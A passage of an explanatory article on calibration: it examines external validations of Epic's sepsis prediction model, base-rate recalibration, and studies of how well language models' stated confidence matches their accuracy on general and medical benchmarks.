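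Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, by researchers at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, pooled the outside evaluations published up to August 2025 and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models.

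### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A later Michigan study found a different fault in the original model. Jenna Wiens, Donna Tjandra and others tested its scores for 77,000 adults, varying the point in the hospital stay after which they excluded scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports the results as percentages, but they are AUROCs. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, close to chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

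Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model that uses such orders as inputs will give high scores to the patients doctors are worried about, and those patients often do have sepsis. The score is then accurate but too late to help. A single AUROC for the whole stay does not show this problem, which affects any prediction based on the decisions it is supposed to inform.

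### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the original's single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

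In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which has the same lead author as the 2021 study, Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four health systems. All four had retrained the model locally. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis |
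|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The original model, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site. The last column includes only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. These early scores are still worse than later ones, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas the original model's advantage had almost disappeared among early scores.

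These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live, and the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the definition. Sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

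Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, because clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, never saw the scores. Over 198,494 visits, a locally trained version had an AUROC of 0.89. Counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. The paper concludes that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. Sepsis may have been more common among the patients who remained in that comparison, since a measure of how many flagged patients really have sepsis went up, and this change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

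The Massachusetts study is also the clearest on calibration. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. The ECE was 0.05, but only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk. Dutta and colleagues call the calibration relatively poor, though the same ECE would be respectable for a system answering exam questions. Clinicians should read the revised score as a ranking of patients by risk.

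The least favourable result comes from a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, in which Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston. They scored the data in two ways, one of which was the method most studies use, judging each stay by its highest score. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25. But the method ignores false alerts early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis also went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

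Tuttle and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell further to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later, useful ones.

Similar hourly or shorter-term checks gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, so 0.62 is probably not typical. Local training may explain some of the difference. The averaging may also contribute, because Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. In all these studies, however, most alerts were false.

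### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have sepsis, and a second hospital, where 7% have it, installs the same model. Patients with sepsis look alike in both hospitals, and so do patients without it. Of 1,000 patients in the first hospital, 200 have sepsis and 800 don't. If 20 from each group score 50%, that score is correct because half of those 40 patients have sepsis.

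Of 1,000 patients in the new hospital, 70 have sepsis and 930 don't. One in ten of those with sepsis (7 patients) still scores 50%, and so does one in 40 of the others (about 23 patients). Only 7 of these 30 patients have sepsis, so their score should be about 23%, not 50%.

The general correction uses log-odds. The log-odds of the base rate are ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.39, in the original hospital and ln(0.07/0.93), or −2.59, in the new one. Each finding in the record carries the same weight as before, so only the starting value changes, and every patient's log-odds fall by the difference, 1.20. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of 0, which fall to −1.20, so the corrected prediction is 1/(1 + e^1.20), or 23%. Similarly, 80% becomes 55% and 20% becomes 7%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

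Differences of this size are common. Sepsis occurred in 7.1% of visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 2.2% at MetroHealth, a gap of 1.22 in log-odds. If nothing else differed, a predicted risk of 50% that was accurate in Oregon would again correspond to an actual risk of about 23% at MetroHealth.

The hospitals differ in more than their base rates, as the thresholds in the table show. Michigan, with a base rate of 5.9%, had the lowest threshold, and Emory, with 3.7%, had the highest. For an unchanged model, the score that catches 60% of cases doesn't depend on the base rate. If local training had only adjusted each model to its base rate, hospitals with less sepsis would have lower thresholds.

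Besides moving the starting value, a hospital with enough past cases can multiply all the log-odds by a constant to pull in scores that are too extreme at both ends. For a score that was never a probability, it can look up how often past patients with similar scores had sepsis. It can also retrain the whole model, as the revised version allows. All of this takes data and staff. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to support data scientists who can do such checks. Small hospitals may also have too few cases. The two smallest in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 between them in over five months.

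### What recalibration cannot repair

Shifting or stretching a model's scores can't make weak predictors more informative. Doing this to the scores the original model gave before a blood culture would have moved nearly all of them close to the base rate, leaving them calibrated but useless for identifying patients with sepsis.

A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for particular groups. The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the Massachusetts study, the revised model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill and patients are harder to tell apart by risk.

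Coding is a harder problem because recalibration treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. If a hospital switches definitions, its base rate appears to change even though its patients are the same. The log-odds step would then adjust scores that may already have been right.

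Changes in treatment alter what the inputs mean. If a hospital begins to test lactate in everyone with a fever, an order for the test becomes weaker evidence of sepsis, and adjusting only the model's starting value leaves the weight on that order too high. Successful treatment also distorts the outcome data. When an alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, it counts as a false alarm in the record. Recalibrating on such records would lower the scores of patients like those the alert helped.

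### What the clinician can see

The alert prompts the clinician to consider treating the patient for sepsis. Epic said in 2021 that hospital administrators have access to the model's full formula and inputs. This access helps a hospital audit it, but a doctor at the bedside needs to know which of the patient's findings raised the score.

For a logistic regression, such a list comes directly from the arithmetic. In the invented example, lactate contributed 1.2, the heartbeat 0.8 and age 0.5. Like MYCIN's display of its rules, the list would accurately show how the score was calculated but not give a medical reason for it. The revised model is harder to explain this way. Its trees combine findings and no input has a fixed weight, so any list of contributions depends on the method used to divide the credit. Even so, a list could expose the circularity that the Michigan researchers found. If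 "antibiotics ordered" is at the top, the doctor can see that the score reflects her own or a colleague's suspicion.

The validation studies compare scores with outcomes, so they do not test whether seeing the inputs helps. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, clinicians did not see even the scores. There is also little evidence that the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study of Epic's model that suggests better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. That study identified its patients from billing codes. If the campaign around the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no one.

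## Language models asked how sure they are

The Epic model predicts one thing, and Epic fitted it to records of what happened to past patients. A large language model will answer almost any question and give a percentage when asked, whether or not anyone has compared such percentages with results. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers were right when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, but much less closely afterward. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in a list of published calibration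 results, calls this a rare case of a developer acknowledging such a finding about a leading model. Later tests of stated confidence have mostly found overconfidence, but the amount depends heavily on the questions, and many models are underconfident on easy ones.

### Why post-training can harm calibration

GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training, although its accuracy apparently did not. Across the exams in OpenAI's report, it did equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after. The calibration result is for token confidence, the probability GPT-4 assigned to each answer option, rather than a percentage it wrote out.

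A likely explanation is that the two stages of training reward different things. In the first stage, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper, so accurate probabilities give the lowest expected penalty. Post-training often rewards answers that people prefer, and accurate probabilities do not necessarily earn the highest expected reward.

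*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The original and a version with extra training on example answers both learned under proper scores, and they were better calibrated than the third, which also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The tests grouped answers by meaning, so the confidence they measured is close to agreement confidence. Step-by-step reasoning could also harm calibration. The paper's theory is that a model is calibrated when it can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

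### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Chatbot users see the percentage the model writes, usually after post-training and some reasoning, and rarely see these probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested these written percentages in 11 models. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, and list where they departed from it.

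Five of the models were marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all eleven.

In most prompts, the researchers asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability. On multiple-choice questions the model had to divide its probability among the options. The researchers kept only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

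On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the appendix's results for each model by the number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap. The table shows averages over the 11 models for each set.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
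| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer written in advance | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

The overall figure of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions. A study with more science questions and fewer true-or-false ones could have found no overconfidence.

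HaluEval also differs from the other sets because overconfidence on it means a readiness to accept planted mistakes. The prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and the 52% is the share that were true. Claude Sonnet 4 rated these answers 96% likely to be right on average.

On the logic puzzles, four models got 95% to 97% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%, so the overall average does not describe any of them. Those seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% stated confidence.

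A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on one set by luck. OpenAI's o3's stated confidence averaged 83% on the true-or-false questions, and it got 86% right, for an ECE of 0.04. But its confidence also averaged 83% on the science questions and 82% on the logic puzzles, where it got 98% and 97% right. Its confidence was almost the same on all three sets, and the true-or-false questions happened to be about as hard as that confidence implied.

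### True probabilities from life tables

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. One question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model must guess his age at death and state how certain it is that the guess is within five years. The researchers varied the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

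LifeEval takes the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. Suppose a man has reached 90 and the model guesses that he will die at 91, with a margin of one year, so the guess is right if he dies at 90, 91 or 92. If the chance of dying is 16% at 90, 18% at 91 and 20% at 92 (invented figures), the probability that the guess is right is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 45%. A model that states 70% is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Because the true probability is known, LifeEval can check a single stated percentage, whereas most calibration tests need many outcomes.

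With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did.

The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, and the chat models 0.150. Accuracy explains little of this difference. The best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%. Claude Haiku 3 was almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 3.7, but its average stated confidence was 80%, compared with 53% for Sonnet.

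The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means roughly that confidence stays the same however hard the question is, and 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.732 for chat models and 0.168 for reasoning models.

One reason to be careful with the comparison between reasoning and chat models is that the labels may not describe how the models ran. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, solved 97% of the logic puzzles, as many as o3, while the two Claude models labeled as reasoning models solved 42% and 45%. This suggests that Gemini reasoned at length and the Claude models did not.

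The life tables are also public, so a model may have learned them in training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence that specific table values were used in at least 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and less than 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. The two Claude models still had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model, though GPT-4o was close at 0.085. The reasoning models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from memorised tables, but the evidence for this comes from just two models.

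Recalling a life table is a valid way to answer these questions, but it lets the model calculate its confidence instead of judging its own answer. LifeEval is therefore a poor guide to questions where no such table exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE on LifeEval, 0.025, but on the true-or-false questions its stated confidence averaged 99% and it was right 85% of the time.

### The hard-easy effect

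Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The results of Michael and colleagues show this effect clearly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models, including some small open ones. For every model, the gap between average confidence and accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones. It rose from −2.5 points to 19.6 for the Claude model and from 10.8 to 37.2 for the GPT model.

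Part of the effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose half the questions are easy, so that a model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that it gets 40% right. The model correctly classifies questions of each kind as easy or hard four times out of five. When it classifies a question as easy, its chance of answering correctly is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. When it classifies a question as hard, the chance is 50%. A model that states these figures as its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

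Suppose a researcher now sorts the questions by their real difficulty. On the hard ones, the model states 50% confidence four times out of five and 80% the rest of the time, so its average confidence is 56%, but it gets only 40% right. On the easy ones, its average confidence is 74% and it gets 90% right. The model looks overconfident by 16 points on hard questions and underconfident by 16 on easy ones, even though its percentages are well calibrated overall. Any system that can't judge difficulty perfectly will show some of this effect.

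Each LifeEval question includes the margin, though, so a model doesn't have to guess whether it is one year or 20. A perfectly calibrated model would also have an ECE of about zero, whereas the chat models had an ECE of 0.150. The artefact can explain why errors on hard and easy questions point in opposite directions, but not an error of that size. Michael and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, and add that models are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

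Average overconfidence across mixed questions is therefore not a reliable estimate for a particular use. A doctor or lawyer is more likely to consult the software about a difficult case than a routine one, so its answers will probably be more overconfident than the average.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 more recent models: five versions of GPT-5, six Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, and four Gemini models from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than any of these.

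The test has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first author wrote them all and keeps them private so that they can't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require exact calculations, and a third quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are supposed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

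Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models scored worse, which the paper treats as a sign of poor calibration.

That benchmark is misleading, because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way of separating them:

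Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the amount that miscalibrated percentages add to the Brier score, and resolution is the amount subtracted for giving higher percentages to answers that are more often right. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy. A system that always states its overall accuracy has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is a(1 − a).

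A random guesser who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. A system that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% scores 0.214, which is worse, because the outcome of each answer is harder to predict. It is therefore fairer to compare each model's score with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy. The table includes that second score for some of the models.

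| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
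| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the constant report by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.040, so more of Gemini's good score comes from being right more often. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than 0.1875, but its percentages still carried useful information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were about as useful as a single fixed number, and Flash-Lite's were much worse. Flash-Lite gave most of its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and the answers with high figures were often wrong.

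ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline. That baseline is one volunteer, who answered the questions once, with internet access and a minute for each. The two best models beat the volunteer's Brier score by 0.002, while Claude Opus 4.6's own score had a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs. On ECE the volunteer did better than every model. One person can't show how people in general would do, and this one happened to be very well calibrated.

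If a model declined to answer or gave no readable choice, the researchers picked an answer at random and assigned it 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. But this method counts a refusal as a perfectly calibrated guess, and most refusals came from models declining to reproduce a word from a copyrighted book. Refusing therefore helps a model that would have been confidently wrong and hurts one that would have answered correctly. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so its score is a weaker measure of its confidence than the other models' scores are. The two leaders hardly ever refused.

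On the "unknowable" questions, models often stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggests for a pure guess, but the stronger models were right far more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than the author intended. The paper correctly describes these models as underconfident, but they may just have been following the instructions about guessing.

These results only modestly support the claim that more reasoning improves calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was no better at high effort (0.121). GPT-5 was also slightly less accurate at low effort, and its score there had a standard deviation of 0.016 over only three runs, so chance could account for part of the gap of 0.020 to 0.024 between low effort and the other two settings.

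### From easy trivia to Humanity's Last Exam

Stated confidence can look very reliable on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on 99 trivia questions. The DeepSeek model had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, and the Claude Sonnet model had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. The DeepSeek model got 91% of the questions right, so its AUROC depends on only nine wrong answers, and 99 questions are too few to establish an ECE that low.

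Humanity's Last Exam, at the other extreme, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Its public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, shows each model's accuracy and, for most models, a calibration error based on stated confidence. When the test came out, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

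The leaderboard uses the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. In the earlier example of twenty answers, with gaps of 20 points and zero, the ECE was 10% and the RMS error would be about 14%. The RMS errors on the exam are therefore not directly comparable with the ECEs above, though the difference in method is far too small to explain errors of 80%.

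Both accuracy and calibration have improved. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that the two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50%, and the lowest calibration error for any model was 34%. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%, and the lowest calibration error was 20%.

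Some of this improvement follows from the rise in accuracy, because an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks if it answers more questions correctly at the same confidence. Comparing models of equal accuracy removes this effect. The second and third models on the autumn leaderboard were right 46.50% and 46.44% of the time, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an encyclopaedia article on the test, identifies the third model as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If that model had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been about 54%.

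That model is one of the two with the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, where its ECE was under 9%. The other, Claude Opus 4.6, had an ECE of about 7% on that benchmark. An earlier version of the *Humanity's Last Exam* article reports a calibration error of 46% for Opus 4.6 on the exam. So the same models can be among the best calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on another.

The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates the contrast. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance when it was multiple choice. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 1,000 questions at 80% confidence, it would get about 200 wrong, and a test made up of only those questions would show 80% confidence and zero accuracy. The distortion is weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, but it remains to the extent that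 they make the same mistakes as the older ones.

Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a confident right answer then counts as wrong. The encyclopaedia article reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated the finding and has since launched a version that it keeps revising. Neither problem can explain why two models with the same accuracy on the same questions had calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

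There is less evidence for the newest models. The encyclopaedia article reports that, as of May 2026, calibration error on the exam was 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Meta's Muse Spark. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a new entry with an accuracy of 46.1%, but does not give a calibration error for it.

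## Stated confidence on medical questions

Researchers who test stated confidence in medicine often start with exam questions, because thousands are available with agreed answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They chose 100 at random from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions. Each model explained its reasoning and picked an answer. In a second prompt, the researchers showed the model the question and its answer, and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They divided the score by 100 and treated it as a probability.

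| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | ECE | ECE rank | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 3 | 0.060 | 1 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 1 | 0.063 | 2 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 4 | 0.091 | 3 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 6 | 0.092 | 4 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 2 | 0.094 | 5 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 5 | 0.127 | 6 | 0.143 |

The last column is the error rate, which equals the ECE a model would have if it always stated 100% confidence. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, and its ECE was almost the same as if it had always stated 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, only 0.003 below GPT-5's. Both models' ECEs varied far more than that between specialties (a standard deviation of 0.019 for Claude and 0.030 for GPT-5), so the study doesn't show that Claude was better calibrated than GPT-5.

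Boie and colleagues also conclude that larger models generally have better "self-knowledge", because GPT-5 had a lower ECE than its two smaller versions. But GPT-5 got more questions right, and higher accuracy alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, had an ECE 0.062 lower than if it had always stated 100%, the largest improvement among the six models. GPT-5's improvement was only 0.026. This doesn't prove that smaller models have better self-knowledge, since GPT-5-nano may just tend to state lower confidence. The researchers would have needed a measure of discrimination to settle the question.

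### Differences between specialties

Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin disease may be common in the training data and questions about it may have clear-cut answers, while questions on prevention may be more ambiguous. They acknowledge that they did not test these explanations or control for difficulty.

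One hundred questions per specialty is a small sample. If a model were equally good at every specialty, chance alone would make its accuracy vary between them with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The observed standard deviations ranged from 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 to 6.5 for GPT-4o. Some of the variation is therefore real, at least for GPT-4o, but picking out the best and worst of twenty specialties exaggerates it. Averaging over six models removes only some of this chance variation, because they all answered the same questions, and an unusually hard batch would have raised the calibration error of several models at once.

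Small samples also inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answered 50 questions at 95% confidence, 30 at 90% and 20 at 80% would have an average ECE of about 0.04, so the figure for skin could be mostly chance. The 0.141 for social and preventive medicine is too large to explain that way, so a doctor with a question in that field has reason to discount the models' stated confidence. The results don't support a precise ranking of the specialties in between.

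### What an ECE of 0.10 does not mean

ECE measures the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction, so it does not show how often a system is confidently wrong. Boie and colleagues nevertheless write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A system that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no mistakes. One that always states 60% and is right half the time also has an ECE of 0.10, but none of its many mistakes is confident. One that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, although one in ten of its answers is confidently wrong. The claim does hold for a system that always states 100% and is right 90% of the time, which is close to what Gemini 2.5 seems to have done.

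A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can rise because the model has improved. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a model whose average confidence stayed at 0.84 during training while its score for correctly extracting information rose from 0.819 to 0.986. Its ECE rose because the model had become underconfident.

The wording of the Charité prompt is another difficulty. Its instruction was to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where higher numbers mean more certainty, not to give a probability. A pure guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so if a model correctly reported complete uncertainty with a score of 0, the analysis would count it as underconfident by 25 points. The study measures what happens when a reader takes such a rating as a percentage chance, which users may well do. But as Boie and colleagues acknowledge,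 some of the differences between models may come from how they use the scale.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A doctor deciding which answers to double-check needs a model's confidence to be lower on the wrong ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 older models were, on average, only slightly less confident when they were wrong. The researchers took 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, and asked the models to divide 100% among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o had a gap of 5.4 points, among the largest, while Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

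The more accurate models in that study were underconfident on average. GPT-4o got 74% of questions right with an average confidence of 63%, while the less accurate GPT-3.5 got 49% right with an average confidence of 82%. GPT-4o's confidence was still a poor guide to whether an individual answer was right.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared models' stated confidence with their token confidence, the probability a model assigns to the answer it chooses. They gave nine models about 2,500 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam (the paper gives both 2,487 and 2,522) and had each model rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80% and usually a multiple of five. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini,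 a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token confidence had a higher AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

The difference matters in practice. If a doctor had double-checked every GPT-4o answer below the best cut-off for stated confidence, she would have reviewed about 38% of the answers and caught 74% of the errors. With token confidence, she would have reviewed about 28% and caught 87%. (The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same answers, so these figures are somewhat flattering.)

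Token confidence worked less well as a probability. For GPT-4o, its Brier score was 0.09, compared with 0.10 for stated confidence. A model that always stated its own accuracy of 89% would also have scored about 0.10. The best cut-off for GPT-4o's token confidence rounded to 100%, so the useful information lay in tiny differences between very high numbers. A hospital would have to convert these numbers into realistic percentages before showing them to anyone.

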